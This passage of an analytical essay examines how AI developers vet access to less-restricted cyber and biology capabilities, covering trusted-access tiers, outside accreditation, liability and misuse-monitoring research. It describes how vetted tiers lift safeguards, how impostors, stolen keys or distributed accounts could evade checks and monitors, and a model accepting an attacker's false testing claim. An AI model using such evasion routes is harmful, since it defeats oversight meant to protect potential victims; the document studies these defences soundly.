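Anthropic measured how much each tier unlocks by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multi-stage hacking challenges five times each. Help Net Security reports that without membership the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access they blocked 46 at some point, and the model completed the other four. With Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68 per cent. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), the model's success rate without safeguards is 67.6 per cent,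 so the cyber safeguards did nothing to limit an approved red team on these tasks. Real-time blocks still apply to actions such as deploying ransomware, but for much of the work at this tier Anthropic relies on vetting applicants correctly and detecting those it should not have admitted.

A hypothetical calculation shows why a light check may be enough for Defense Access but not for Red Team Access. Suppose that wrongly admitting someone to Defense Access does ten times as much harm as wrongly refusing a real defender. Anthropic should then admit applicants whose chance of being hostile is below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. If harm grows in proportion to the number of attacks the model completes, a wrong admission to Red Team Access is 8.5 times as harmful as one to Defense Access, and the limit falls to 1 in 86, or about 1.2 per cent. This assumes that a wrong refusal does the same harm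 in both programs. A real red team probably loses more from a refusal than an ordinary defender does, which would raise the limit somewhat.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI began with a pilot, Trusted Access for Cyber, which launched on 5 February 2026 and relied mainly on identity. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone fixing the code or from someone planning to exploit it. According to OpenAI's developer page *Cyber Safety*, individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could request access for a whole team through their OpenAI representative. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme.

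In April OpenAI said it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added higher tiers with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse security work less often. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company promised "clear, objective criteria", such as identity checks, instead of arbitrary decisions about who may defend themselves. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

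OpenAI screened users more strictly for its more capable models. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that in May OpenAI offered a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. By June OpenAI was describing Trusted Access as the way it governed Daybreak, its line of security products, and it reserved GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised offensive work, with stronger verification. On 10 August it divided access into Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, and Daybreak Red, for advanced research and authorised attacks. GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November, and even members of Daybreak Red need separate approval to use it.

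OpenAI says it considers an applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion can't be objective in the sense that OpenAI promised in April, as an identity check can, and it is likely to favour a large security company over a person who works alone.

The gap between the August tiers is very large. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models answered advanced requests, such as those for exploit chains or login bypasses. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 per cent, the same model with Blue answered 2.0 per cent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red members can use, answered 95.0 per cent. Blue removes a layer of screening around the model, but the model itself still refuses most of these requests. The figures count answers, not successful attacks,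 so they aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. But both companies give an individual with a verified identity only a small part of what they give an approved red team.

Anthropic is more open than OpenAI about the evidence it wants. OpenAI says it may ask about an organisation's cybersecurity capabilities, its planned work and "verification or trust information", but doesn't list what would be enough. An honest small firm can use a detailed list such as Anthropic's to see what to collect, though a dishonest one can also use it to see what to forge. Anthropic limits the risk of forgery by preferring evidence it can check at the source, such as a public registry, and by warning that a screenshot usually won't do. On balance, publishing the list seems better.

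OpenAI focuses more on checks at the time of use. The normal safeguards apply unless a member switches on the relaxed ones for a particular request. Since 1 September, individual members have needed hardware security keys, small devices that confirm a login. Organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface must also connect from approved network addresses.

### People who test the model itself

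Both programmes are for people who use a model to protect or test some other system. Anthropic's ordinary approval covers security work on a member's own code, products and infrastructure, along with independent bug bounty research. OpenAI's covers systems that the member owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. Neither set of rules mentions people who test the model itself, so an evaluator would have to argue that her work fits one of the existing categories.

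At least one evaluator, Sunglasses, reports in its public log, *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, that Anthropic approved it in April 2026 and that it then ran six evaluations across four Claude models. Sunglasses calls the programme a "narrow lane for responsible cybersecurity evaluation of frontier models", whereas Anthropic described it, in *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, as a way for cybersecurity practitioners to continue legitimate work that Anthropic's safeguards interrupt. The log suggests that Anthropic once approved an organisation that evaluates its models, but it does not establish that Anthropic approves organisations because they are evaluators. The approval also came under the older programme, which had a single level of access.

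Even an evaluator who was admitted would find the tiers poorly suited to her work. Someone working alone can get only Defense Access. If she repeated Anthropic's test with Claude Opus 5.5, she would see four successes in 50 attempts and might conclude that the model was mediocre at hacking, although it succeeds in about two thirds of attempts without safeguards. An evaluator testing whether the public safeguards hold would have to use an ordinary account, because membership relaxes those safeguards, and would risk looking like an attacker. The programme doesn't help biology evaluators, because it changes only the cyber safeguards.

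People who test models have separate routes, mostly by invitation or agreement. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic invited people to look for universal jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Participants from an earlier programme joined first, and newcomers could apply for an invitation if they were experienced red teamers or had shown skill at finding jailbreaks. The main credential was competence, and Anthropic authorised participants by inviting them.

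Institutions such as the UK's AISI test models by arrangement with the developers, but such an arrangement doesn't guarantee enough access. In December 2026 Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, said OpenAI had narrowed the access it gave Apollo during a four-month safety pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI already knew who Apollo was, so the dispute was about how much access a trusted evaluator should have.

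### Stolen keys

A thief who copies an API key, the secret string that a program uses to log in, from a member of Anthropic's Defense Access programme gets the member's verified status without passing any checks. Until 15 December 2026, the programme accepts keys only if they expire within seven days, and after that it accepts no keys at all. If thefts happen at random times, a seven-day key has on average three and a half days left when it is stolen. At one request a second, the thief could send about 300,000 requests in that time. GTG-1002 sent more than one request a second at its peak.

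Anthropic recommends that members move to Workload Identity Federation, a system in which the member's software proves its identity and receives a short-lived pass instead of using a stored key. The rules for the two higher tiers are slightly inconsistent, because the list of required controls mentions replacing keys every seven days, while the set-up instructions for Anthropic's developer console require members to turn keys off.

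Short-lived passes make a copied secret much less useful. They protect less against someone who takes over an approved employee's computer, or an employee who decides to sell access, because the requests then come from an approved device. Limiting the number of users reduces both risks. If each approved user had a 0.5 per cent chance per year of being compromised or turning dishonest, independently of the others, the chance of this happening to at least one user in a year would be about 31 per cent for a team of 75 and about 12 per cent for a team of 25. The 0.5 per cent is invented, and colleagues who share a network are not independent, but limiting the number of users clearly still reduces the risk. In Anthropic's console, an organisation that exceeds its user limit loses special access in all of its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

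### A reseller behind one account

Even when a reseller's identity is genuine, its requests come from customers whom the developer has not checked. One of the scientists in Anthropic's biology cases reached Claude through a reseller. OpenAI warned in April that it may know less about the user and purpose of a request that arrives through a third-party platform.

Both companies forbid members to pass on their access, but they allow some intermediaries on terms designed to ensure that only verified users operate the model. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, a security firm's staff use Claude on a customer's behalf, and the customer receives finished work without prompting the model or seeing its raw output. Each service needs separate approval and sign-off from a named company officer. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products whose customers can't direct the model,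 but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts.

OpenAI has a partner programme for companies such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike. Approved partners get direct access, but their customers do not automatically get it too, according to it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*. For ordinary coding platforms built on Claude, Anthropic has each user link an account and apply individually. This is sensible because the credential then belongs to the person using the model.

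These rules work for intermediaries that ask permission. A reseller that hides its customers will describe their traffic as its own internal work, and developers can't disprove this from its registration papers. They have to find such resellers by their traffic or by links between accounts.

### A banned operator with a new name

Identity checks make bans harder to evade, which is probably the best argument for them. Someone banned by email address can return within minutes using a new one. If the ban is tied to a passport and a face, that person must borrow or buy another identity, or send a colleague who hasn't been banned. The checks can't reveal what a newcomer intends.

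The effect of Anthropic's credential checks depends on the access tier. For Defense Access, a new individual applicant needs a photo ID, possibly a selfie, and a plausible description of their work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, and applicants it refuses can apply again after seven. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm needs a year of registration, two certified testers, and a recent client or report. A forger can't quickly create a company with a year of real history, but can buy one.

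Criminals who work for money may give up at that point, but an intelligence service can supply a genuine passport in a new name, register companies well in advance and pay its officers to pass exams. It could then truthfully answer most of Anthropic's questions about identity and competence. Its only difficulty would be proving authorisation, if someone checked with the target's owner.

### A real scientist at a military institute

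This applicant's passport, publications and institutional approval are all genuine, but the developer may still not know what her results are for, as with the planned chikungunya research.

Authorisation gives a developer much less assurance in biology than in cybersecurity. A bank that authorises an attack on its own network is the party most exposed to the damage, whereas the people who might suffer from a biological weapon have not agreed to an institute's work on a virus. The institute may also be the body that the developer is worried about. A credential scheme that works tolerably well for penetration testers can therefore fail for biologists, even if both groups submit equally good documents.

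The same problem arises in the Cyber Verification Program, which doesn't cover biology, when a military laboratory employs a security researcher. In October Anthropic listed factors that might lead it to refuse an organisation: the legal environment, the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access, and the risk that capabilities might be diverted. It also said that it took "a more cautious approach" to organisations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. By December the help page no longer included this list. The December rules listed separate evidence for government red teams, so government work did not in itself disqualify an applicant.

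A developer that is cautious in this way treats all the staff of an institution alike. It refuses a researcher because of her employer's customers, and she can correct the decision only by finding another job.

### Real defenders shut out

Some legitimate users are excluded for reasons unrelated to any judgement about them. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, users whom OpenAI had already approved reported losing access to Daybreak Blue in August 2026. One had completed verification on 11 August and lost access on the 19th. Another had used Daybreak Blue for a single day. Several said the site invited them to start verification again as though they had never done it.

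OpenAI replied in the thread that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", who would need to verify themselves again through a new link sent by email. It said this was not the experience it wanted to deliver. The new check also failed for some of them. One user reported being rejected three times, after which the site would not let him try again. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user who had been a member for more than a month wrote that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed that the fault removed his access, but said they could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new "definitive eligibility result".

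The thread doesn't show how many people lost access or how many got it back, and people who recover it quickly have little reason to post. Some of the new rejections may also have been correct and the first approvals mistaken, but outsiders can't tell because the users received no reasons. OpenAI did confirm that a fault removed valid access, which has the same effect as a ban for a researcher in the middle of an investigation.

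Some independent researchers also think the limits on Blue put them behind attackers, who can use freely downloadable models with the safeguards stripped out, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. They have a point, since refusing a defender does not stop an attacker who uses another model. The limits have also become tighter relative to the models available. By late November, Blue relaxed safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, but members outside organisations approved for Red still faced the usual safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 models.

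The developers say most people don't need more access. OpenAI recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders. It trained GPT-5.6-Cyber partly because researchers had complained of persistent refusals by its predecessor, which answered only 57.3 per cent of the advanced requests. Anthropic says its ordinary models can still review code and help patch known flaws, and warns that even approved members will face some mistaken blocks while it adjusts its safeguards. Admission can also be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security site, reports that Claude blocked its writer's work one morning and that Anthropic approved him the same afternoon.

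Wrongly refusing defenders could leave many vulnerabilities undiscovered. By Anthropic's count, Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. The count relies on the partners' own reports, and they sorted their findings in different ways, but missing even a small fraction of those vulnerabilities would be a serious loss.

Skilled people with no public record have the most trouble passing these checks. Under Anthropic's rules, a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough evidence, and much security work leaves nothing else to show because clients keep the reports secret. A newcomer may need the better tools to find the vulnerabilities that would earn her first credit. Anthropic accepts only organisations for Red Team Access, so even an excellent record won't help someone who works alone. OpenAI has the same rule for Red, although it says some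 individuals have access through an exception that others can't apply for. An independent researcher who needs more than the lowest tier will usually have to join an organisation that can apply.

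## Credentials vouched for by outside bodies

When a developer vets evaluators, it also chooses who may criticise it. It might refuse a researcher because she could be a criminal or because her last paper embarrassed the company, and outsiders can't tell which reason applied. A university, an accreditation body or a government could do the vetting instead. These bodies have their own interests, but they have less to lose from an embarrassing result.

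The evidence that developers misuse this choice is suggestive but not strong. Longpre and colleagues report, from informal discussions, a "strong impression" that knowing people at OpenAI makes it easier to get into the company's programmes. Researchers without such contacts may get no reply, though this may be partly because companies have a backlog of applications. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an account used in research that found a "visual plagiarism problem" in its system. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, add that much academic research on these systems comes from labs with direct connections to the companies they assess. That could happen without anyone wishing to silence critics, since staff with many applications will tend to start with people they know, but the effect on other researchers is much the same.

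### Delegating approval to universities and nonprofits

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers let trusted outside organisations decide which researchers get access. The scheme would work like this:

1. A developer agrees on a network of partners, which could be universities, nonprofits or public bodies. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US public programme that shares computing and other resources with researchers, would help to choose them.
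2. Each partner gets its own API keys, so the developer can trace any request made with them to that partner.
3. The partner reviews researchers' applications and authorises the ones it trusts.
4. If somebody misuses a key, the partner is responsible.

The developer would keep some control over access. An appendix to the proposal sketches a possible process in which researchers register their affiliation, topic and timetable beforehand. If the developer flags an account, it compares the flagged requests with the registration. If it still has concerns, it could suspend the account and contact the researcher's supervisor or institution. If the researcher appeals, the developer could ask the head of department whether the institution stands by the work. Longpre and colleagues expect this to rule out "the vast majority of malicious actors". They have no data to support this, but it is plausible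 for ordinary criminals, who would first have to get a research post.

In the example of the 500 prompts, a university couldn't tell the evaluator from the seller by reading the prompts any better than the developer could. But it may know that she has worked there for six years, who supervises her, and whether colleagues have reviewed her protocol, and it can dismiss her. It can therefore often estimate *q*, the probability that she is hostile, better than the developer can, and it has no commercial reason to refuse her. This advantage disappears if the developer is worried about the institution itself, as it might be with a military institute.

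Longpre and colleagues concede that the scheme would be severely limited if developers chose only a few partners or left out the more critical ones. They suggest starting with international academic organisations and nonprofits such as EleutherAI and MLCommons. A researcher without an institution would still have to persuade one of the partners to accept her.

The cited precedent is an arrangement in which the University of Michigan acts as a trusted intermediary for researchers who want to study data about Meta's users. It shows that a large company will let a university mediate access to sensitive material, but it is weaker evidence of how well a university would prevent misuse of an AI model. A dishonest researcher could do serious harm by exposing the people in Meta's data, but those data already exist and the university can find out what they contain. A model produces new material on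 request, and a university that is good at protecting privacy may have nobody who can judge a virology protocol.

Developers were slow to adopt the idea. In June 2024 Klyman and colleagues wrote that multiple companies had said they would not change their policies on independent research until the government compelled them to. Anthropic has since adopted a similar arrangement for cybersecurity customers, in which organisations with Red Team Access vet most of their own users. But Anthropic alone decides which organisations qualify, and the 2024 proposal was mainly meant to change who makes that choice.

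### Accrediting and registering auditors

The organisations that do the testing can also be approved. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation programme for auditors of AI developers, with tiers and specialist endorsements. It also calls for an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. California has chosen a registry under AB 1405, which became final on 9 September 2026. The table compares the proposal with the law's text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

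| | *Frontier AI Auditing* | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Lead auditors own no shares in the developer; firms avoid depending on one client; people wait before moving between auditor and developer | No interest likely to impair independence; no auditing of one's own work; a 12-month wait for former employees who had a material role in what the audit covers |
| Competence | Deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, plus specialists where needed | The team must collectively have the skills for the audit |
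| Security | Secure environments, monitored devices or work at the developer's offices; liability for leaks | No specific requirement |
| Sanction | Loss of accreditation | Removal from the registry and referral to the state's attorney general |

Most of these rules address problems other than hostile probing. Independence rules protect the public from auditors who are too friendly with the developer. A front company run by an intelligence service would own no shares in the developer and employ none of its former staff, so it could meet these rules more easily than many real experts. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that excluding every specialist who holds shares in AI companies could leave too few auditors, and it would allow them supporting roles if they disclosed their holdings. A spy might well pass the competence test too. Only the security requirements would limit what a hostile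 auditor could take, and California's law has none.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law unless they have registered with the Government Operations Agency. Auditors must submit contact details, any certifications they hold, a description of their services and their operating procedures. The law doesn't require the agency to test their competence before listing them, and the agency must state publicly that registration is not a state endorsement. A developer that finds a firm on the registry will therefore know who the firm claims to be and where to complain about it, but not whether anyone has vetted its staff. Auditors must also keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years, so registered firms will gradually build up archives that thieves would want. The agency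 can adopt further professional standards, which could fill some of these gaps.

California also passed SB 813, which is closer to accreditation. According to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, it sets up a voluntary scheme for "independent verification organizations", with requirements for their expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess. The law takes effect in January 2027.

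Unlike either California law, a new Illinois law makes developers admit an auditor. Governor J. B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent audit every year, which the comparable laws in California and New York do not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement begins a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The law also has provisions on access and reporting, according to the bill summary in BillTrack50's *IL SB0315* (2026).

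These are compliance audits, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes as the first that any US law has required of such developers. An auditor may be able to do much of the work by reading documents and interviewing staff, without sending a dangerous prompt, so the laws are likely to help audit firms more than researchers looking for gaps in a classifier. The cost of an audit also suggests this. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with very high uncertainty, that even its most basic level of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000.

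### Access by public authority

A government can vouch for an evaluator by employing her. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart test models under voluntary agreements with developers. The American institute signed its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, which provided for access to major new models before and after release. Such an agreement makes impersonation difficult, because the developer knows which office to call to check an evaluator's identity. The developer still decides how much access to give the institute.

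Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the information it has already requested isn't enough. The Commission can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It can request access through an API or by other technical means, including source code. Its request must state the legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

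Under Article 92, the Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, from the scientific panel or elsewhere. They must have the relevant expertise, be independent of every AI provider, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The developer doesn't have to approve the experts, so it can't exclude one for having criticised it. But researchers can't invoke Article 92 themselves. Someone who suspects a flaw has to persuade the Commission to investigate, and the Commission can do so only on one of the two grounds. Article 92 moves the choice of evaluator from the developer to a public authority, which may have its own reasons for preferring some experts.

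### A state that also gathers intelligence

Suppose a government institute runs the 500 prompts under an agreement, finds the 20 gaps and reports all of them to the developer. The evaluator is honest and her credentials are real. Her government's intelligence service then asks the institute for a copy of the list of gaps. The service might want to use the model for its own hacking, or to learn how others could.

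No check on the evaluator would reveal this. Like the Biopreparat scientists, she could answer every question truthfully and still serve a purpose she doesn't know about. A government also can't easily cut all contact between its evaluators and its intelligence agencies, because a tester who doesn't know what attackers are trying to do may test for the wrong things. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects its most demanding level of audit to need government involvement, partly for access to national security information.

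Prompt reporting helps somewhat, because the intelligence service's copy loses most of its value once the developer closes the gaps. It helps much less if the institute has a model without safeguards, because the service may then learn attack techniques that remain useful whatever the developer fixes. An agreement can forbid the institute to share what it learns, but the developer would struggle to detect a breach. The AI Act also forbids members of its scientific panel to take instructions from anyone, but that won't stop an expert whom a member state has planted.

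This risk to a developer depends on which state is asking. The developer's home government may already have legal ways to obtain information from it, so a test by that government's institute adds fairly little risk. A foreign institute may give its government a new way to get that information. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that the most demanding audits may need representatives of several jurisdictions. Evaluators from rival states could watch one another, though each extra state could also leak information. Limiting what evaluators can take away seems better than refusing every government-backed institute, which would exclude some of the best-informed evaluators.

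### One dishonest employee

One of the 40 testers at an accredited firm could copy a list of 20 gaps and sell it, even if the accreditation body was right about the firm's ownership, skills and controls.

After a leak, traceable keys would let the developer see which firm had found the gaps and, if each tester had her own key, who had sent the prompts. The developer might still not know who copied the results from a shared folder. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions compartmentalisation, in which different auditors examine different parts of a developer's operations. This doesn't change the chance of hiring a dishonest tester, but it reduces what any one tester can sell. However, a tester who sees only one part may miss a flaw that involves two.

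If the firm would lose its accreditation over one theft, its managers have a strong reason to hide it, and the developer may not learn that it needs to repair the classifier. AB 1405 forbids a registered auditor to retaliate against employees who report it for breaking the law's requirements. But the law has no specific rule about protecting a client's secrets, so the ban probably wouldn't protect an employee who reported the theft. An auditor facing removal from the registry does get notice and a chance to correct the problem, which makes admitting a theft somewhat less risky. An accreditation body could reduce the risk further by punishing a firm much less for a theft it reports promptly than for one it hides.

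### Who pays when a voucher is wrong

Longpre and colleagues would make each partner responsible for misuse of its keys, but they don't define responsibility. It could mean losing the keys, compensating the developer under a contract, or compensating the victims of an attack. These range from the loss of keys, which a university can survive, to compensation for an epidemic, which no university could pay. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for clear liability for auditors who breach confidentiality and safe harbours for those who follow established best practices, without leaving a "liability gap". AB 1405 provides for removing bad auditors and referring them to the authorities, but its text doesn't specify who would compensate those harmed by an auditor's misuse of access, so developers and victims would have to rely on contracts and the general law of negligence.

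A partner with no liability has little reason to be careful, because it gets credit for the research it makes possible while other people bear the harm. Full liability makes a partner too cautious, because it bears all of the harm but gets only part of the benefit.

A hypothetical calculation shows how large this effect could be. A university gains *b* if a researcher it approves is honest and must pay *L* if she is hostile, so approving her is worthwhile only if *q*, the chance that she is hostile, is below *b*/(*b* + *L*). Society's limit, *E*/(*A* + *E*), is 1 in 100 if a false admission does 99 units of harm (*A*) and a false exclusion does 1 (*E*). If the university receives a tenth of the benefit of her work (*b* = 0.1) but is liable for all the harm (*L* = 99), it will refuse anyone whose chance of being hostile is above roughly 1 in 1,000.

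This stricter limit would hurt newcomers most. A professor with 20 years of published work might have an estimated chance of 1 in 2,000 and easily be admitted. A new doctoral student may be just as honest, but the university has less evidence about her and might estimate the chance at 1 in 200. It would refuse her even though society would benefit from admitting her, and she then could not build the record that could have changed its estimate. Longpre and colleagues expect partners to help review applicants in return for wider participation in testing, but that bargain also becomes less attractive as liability rises.

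One remedy is to reduce the university's liability in the same proportion as its benefit. In the example, liability for a tenth of the harm (*L* = 9.9) brings its limit back to 1 in 100. Nobody can measure these quantities well enough to set the figure precisely, but a cap on liability would move the limit in the right direction. The victims would then need compensation from someone else, such as the developer or an insurer.

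Another remedy is to make a voucher liable only if it neglected agreed checks. A university could then approve the doctoral student without risking liability, after confirming her identity, speaking to her supervisor and reviewing her protocol. But a well-prepared spy could pass the same checks, leaving the victims with no claim against the university. Vouchers might also come to care more about completing the checks than about whether they trust the person.

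Liability does less damage when the access is modest. If a newcomer is only testing the public product, a false admission may be only a few times as harmful as a false exclusion, and a university could afford to be liable for much of that harm. Partners could start newcomers on the public product, then vouch for them to get deeper access once they had reported some flaws responsibly. That would suit most researchers who want to test safeguards, but it would delay newcomers whose questions could only be answered with a model that has no safeguards.

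## What monitoring of conduct can show

A developer can see a newcomer's prompts, which a university that vouches for her can't. It can monitor how she uses her account whatever her credentials, and it can do the same for people who never applied for special access. GTG-1002's conduct eventually exposed it, after the model had accepted its claim to be testing. But Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that leading American developers detect and prevent misuse "with mixed success" and must weigh prevention against easy access to their products.

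### What a developer can observe

An account's conduct leaves five main kinds of evidence, and an evaluator's work can resemble a hostile actor's in all of them.

| Evidence | What may look hostile | Why an evaluator may look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Content of requests | Asking for dangerous help or for reasoning the developer hides | She has to ask in order to learn whether the model provides it |
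| Order and volume | Thousands of automated requests on one subject, reworded after each refusal | Answers vary, so she repeats questions, and she rewords those that a safeguard blocks |
| Links between accounts | Shared payment cards, matching timing, identical text | A research team may share a budget, a script and a set of questions |
| Payment and location | Stolen cards, or servers that hide the user's country | She won't use stolen cards, but she may hide her location |
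| Use of the output | A rival model with similar abilities, or a list of gaps for sale | She may publish a flaw before the developer has repaired it |

In most cases, how someone uses a model's output would show whether they are a safety evaluator or a hostile actor, but this happens on other people's computers, so developers usually learn about it indirectly. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team that investigates misuse of Claude, mentions intelligence partners and public sources as well as the company's own detection tools.

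### One request, one account and many accounts

The simplest monitor judges each request by itself. It doesn't have to store anything, and it can act before the model answers. However, a single request may contain no sign of its purpose. According to *DistillGuard* (2026), a test of defences against distillation, a distiller's query is indistinguishable from a legitimate one when it reaches the developer's interface. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any customer might write that, but Anthropic becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

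A harmful project can also consist entirely of harmless-looking parts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes people who sought remote jobs under false identities and asked a model for cover letters and answers to interview questions. A monitor that covers the whole account could detect patterns that a single letter doesn't show, such as one user applying under four names.

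When a developer judges the whole account, heavy users have more chances to look suspicious. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one innocent request in 1,000. Someone who sends 1,000 innocent requests then has a 63 per cent chance of at least one flag, if the errors are independent. A developer that banned accounts at the first flag would lose many of its busiest customers, so it has to consider the number of requests as well as the number of flags. Adjusting for volume helps a busy programmer more than an evaluator of safeguards. In the example of the 500 prompts, the classifier blocked 480, so the account would still look suspicious after the adjustment.

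*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) proposes crediting a monitor for a flag only if it comes after evidence of a harmful project appears and before the model has delivered the harm. No flag could meet this condition in the case of the two people with the same 500 prompts, because the seller reveals his intent only by selling the list, after he has finished testing. A developer could stop him in time by treating the probing itself as the harm, but that would also stop the evaluator.

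A hostile actor can also spread the work over many accounts. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) notes that this defeats monitors that follow one user's pattern, because each account looks innocent. The developer then has to link the accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that if the developer can't link them, monitoring requests alone will not stop split-up projects without harming ordinary users. The developer then also needs a measure such as reliable identities or authorisation, which takes away some of users' access and privacy.

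### Research on hostile query patterns

Researchers were already studying this problem when most of the models at risk were image classifiers. In 2019, Juuti and co-authors proposed PRADA, which checks whether the queries from one account have an unusual distribution. In the same year, Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed stateful detection, which stores past queries and checks for many that are nearly the same. An attacker trying to fool a classifier submits one small variation after another, and an evaluator looking for gaps in a safeguard may do the same.

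Three studies from 2026 apply similar ideas to language models. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare batches of 1,500 queries with past traffic. Their detector works like this:

1. It converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It measures the average similarity between queries within the new batch and within a batch of past traffic, adds the two, and subtracts twice the average similarity between the batches. The result is close to zero if both contain the same mixture of queries.
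3. It raises an alarm if the result is higher than 95 per cent of the results from comparing past batches with each other.

The detector flagged every batch that consisted only of a distiller's queries, and 0.3 per cent of innocent batches. It flagged 59 per cent of batches in which a distiller's queries made up 5 per cent of the total. PRADA, as adapted to the same task by Liu and colleagues, flagged 77.8 per cent of the distiller-only batches and 7.3 per cent of the innocent ones.

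Those false alarm rates may be too low, because ordinary traffic changes. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tried the method of Liu and colleagues on real conversations from a public chat log. The threshold was meant to give 1 per cent false alarms but gave 11.6 per cent.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that looks for cyberattacks divided among many accounts. The monitor scores each conversation for suspiciousness and groups it with similar conversations from other accounts. When a group accumulates enough suspicion, or one conversation is suspicious enough by itself, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether they belong to one campaign.

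With ten innocent conversations for every hostile one, this monitor caught 81 to 87 per cent of campaigns and wrongly refused something in 2.4 to 3.1 per cent of innocent conversations. A monitor that read each conversation separately caught 75 per cent at a similar error rate. With 100 innocent conversations for every hostile one, this monitor caught 66 per cent at an error rate of 1.5 per cent, against 55 per cent for the one that read conversations separately. Reading conversations together therefore helps, but at that error rate a service with a million innocent conversations a day would still interrupt about 15,000 of them. Hostile conversations are also probably much rarer on a real service than one in a hundred.

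Khilar's own monitor looks for groups of accounts that move towards the same subjects in the same week. It compares them with the most closely coordinated groups of ordinary users in earlier weeks, such as students with the same homework. Khilar fixed the design before trying it on 17 weeks of unused data. Three versions caught simple distillation campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 per cent. Disguised campaigns sometimes escaped every version, although a small model trained on the data they collected improved at most 42 per cent as much as one trained on data from an undisguised campaign.

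The conditions favoured the monitor, because the 50 hostile accounts made up 14 to 50 per cent of the accounts it watched. When Khilar reduced their share to 2.5 per cent or less, no version of the monitor both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low. The share could easily be smaller than that on a large commercial service.

None of the three studies included real evaluators among its users, and they classified evaluator-like work differently. Liu and colleagues included questions from public benchmarks (fixed sets of questions for comparing models) in their normal traffic. Brown and colleagues used tasks from public security benchmarks as attacks, though they said they weren't arguing that developers should refuse such tasks. If their monitor flagged an evaluator running those tasks, that would count as a successful detection. Their project also had six red teamers, who spent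 two months trying to defeat the monitor with its designers' permission. These red teamers were the closest to evaluators in any of the studies, and the monitor was meant to catch them.

Khilar came closest to answering the question by simulating innocent teams that ran a mathematics benchmark from three or ten accounts. In the 17 unused weeks, one version of the monitor flagged these teams in 87 to 88 per cent of weeks and distillers in 86 per cent. It was detecting when several accounts turned to the same subject, which happens in both groups.

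### Why identical traffic limits any monitor

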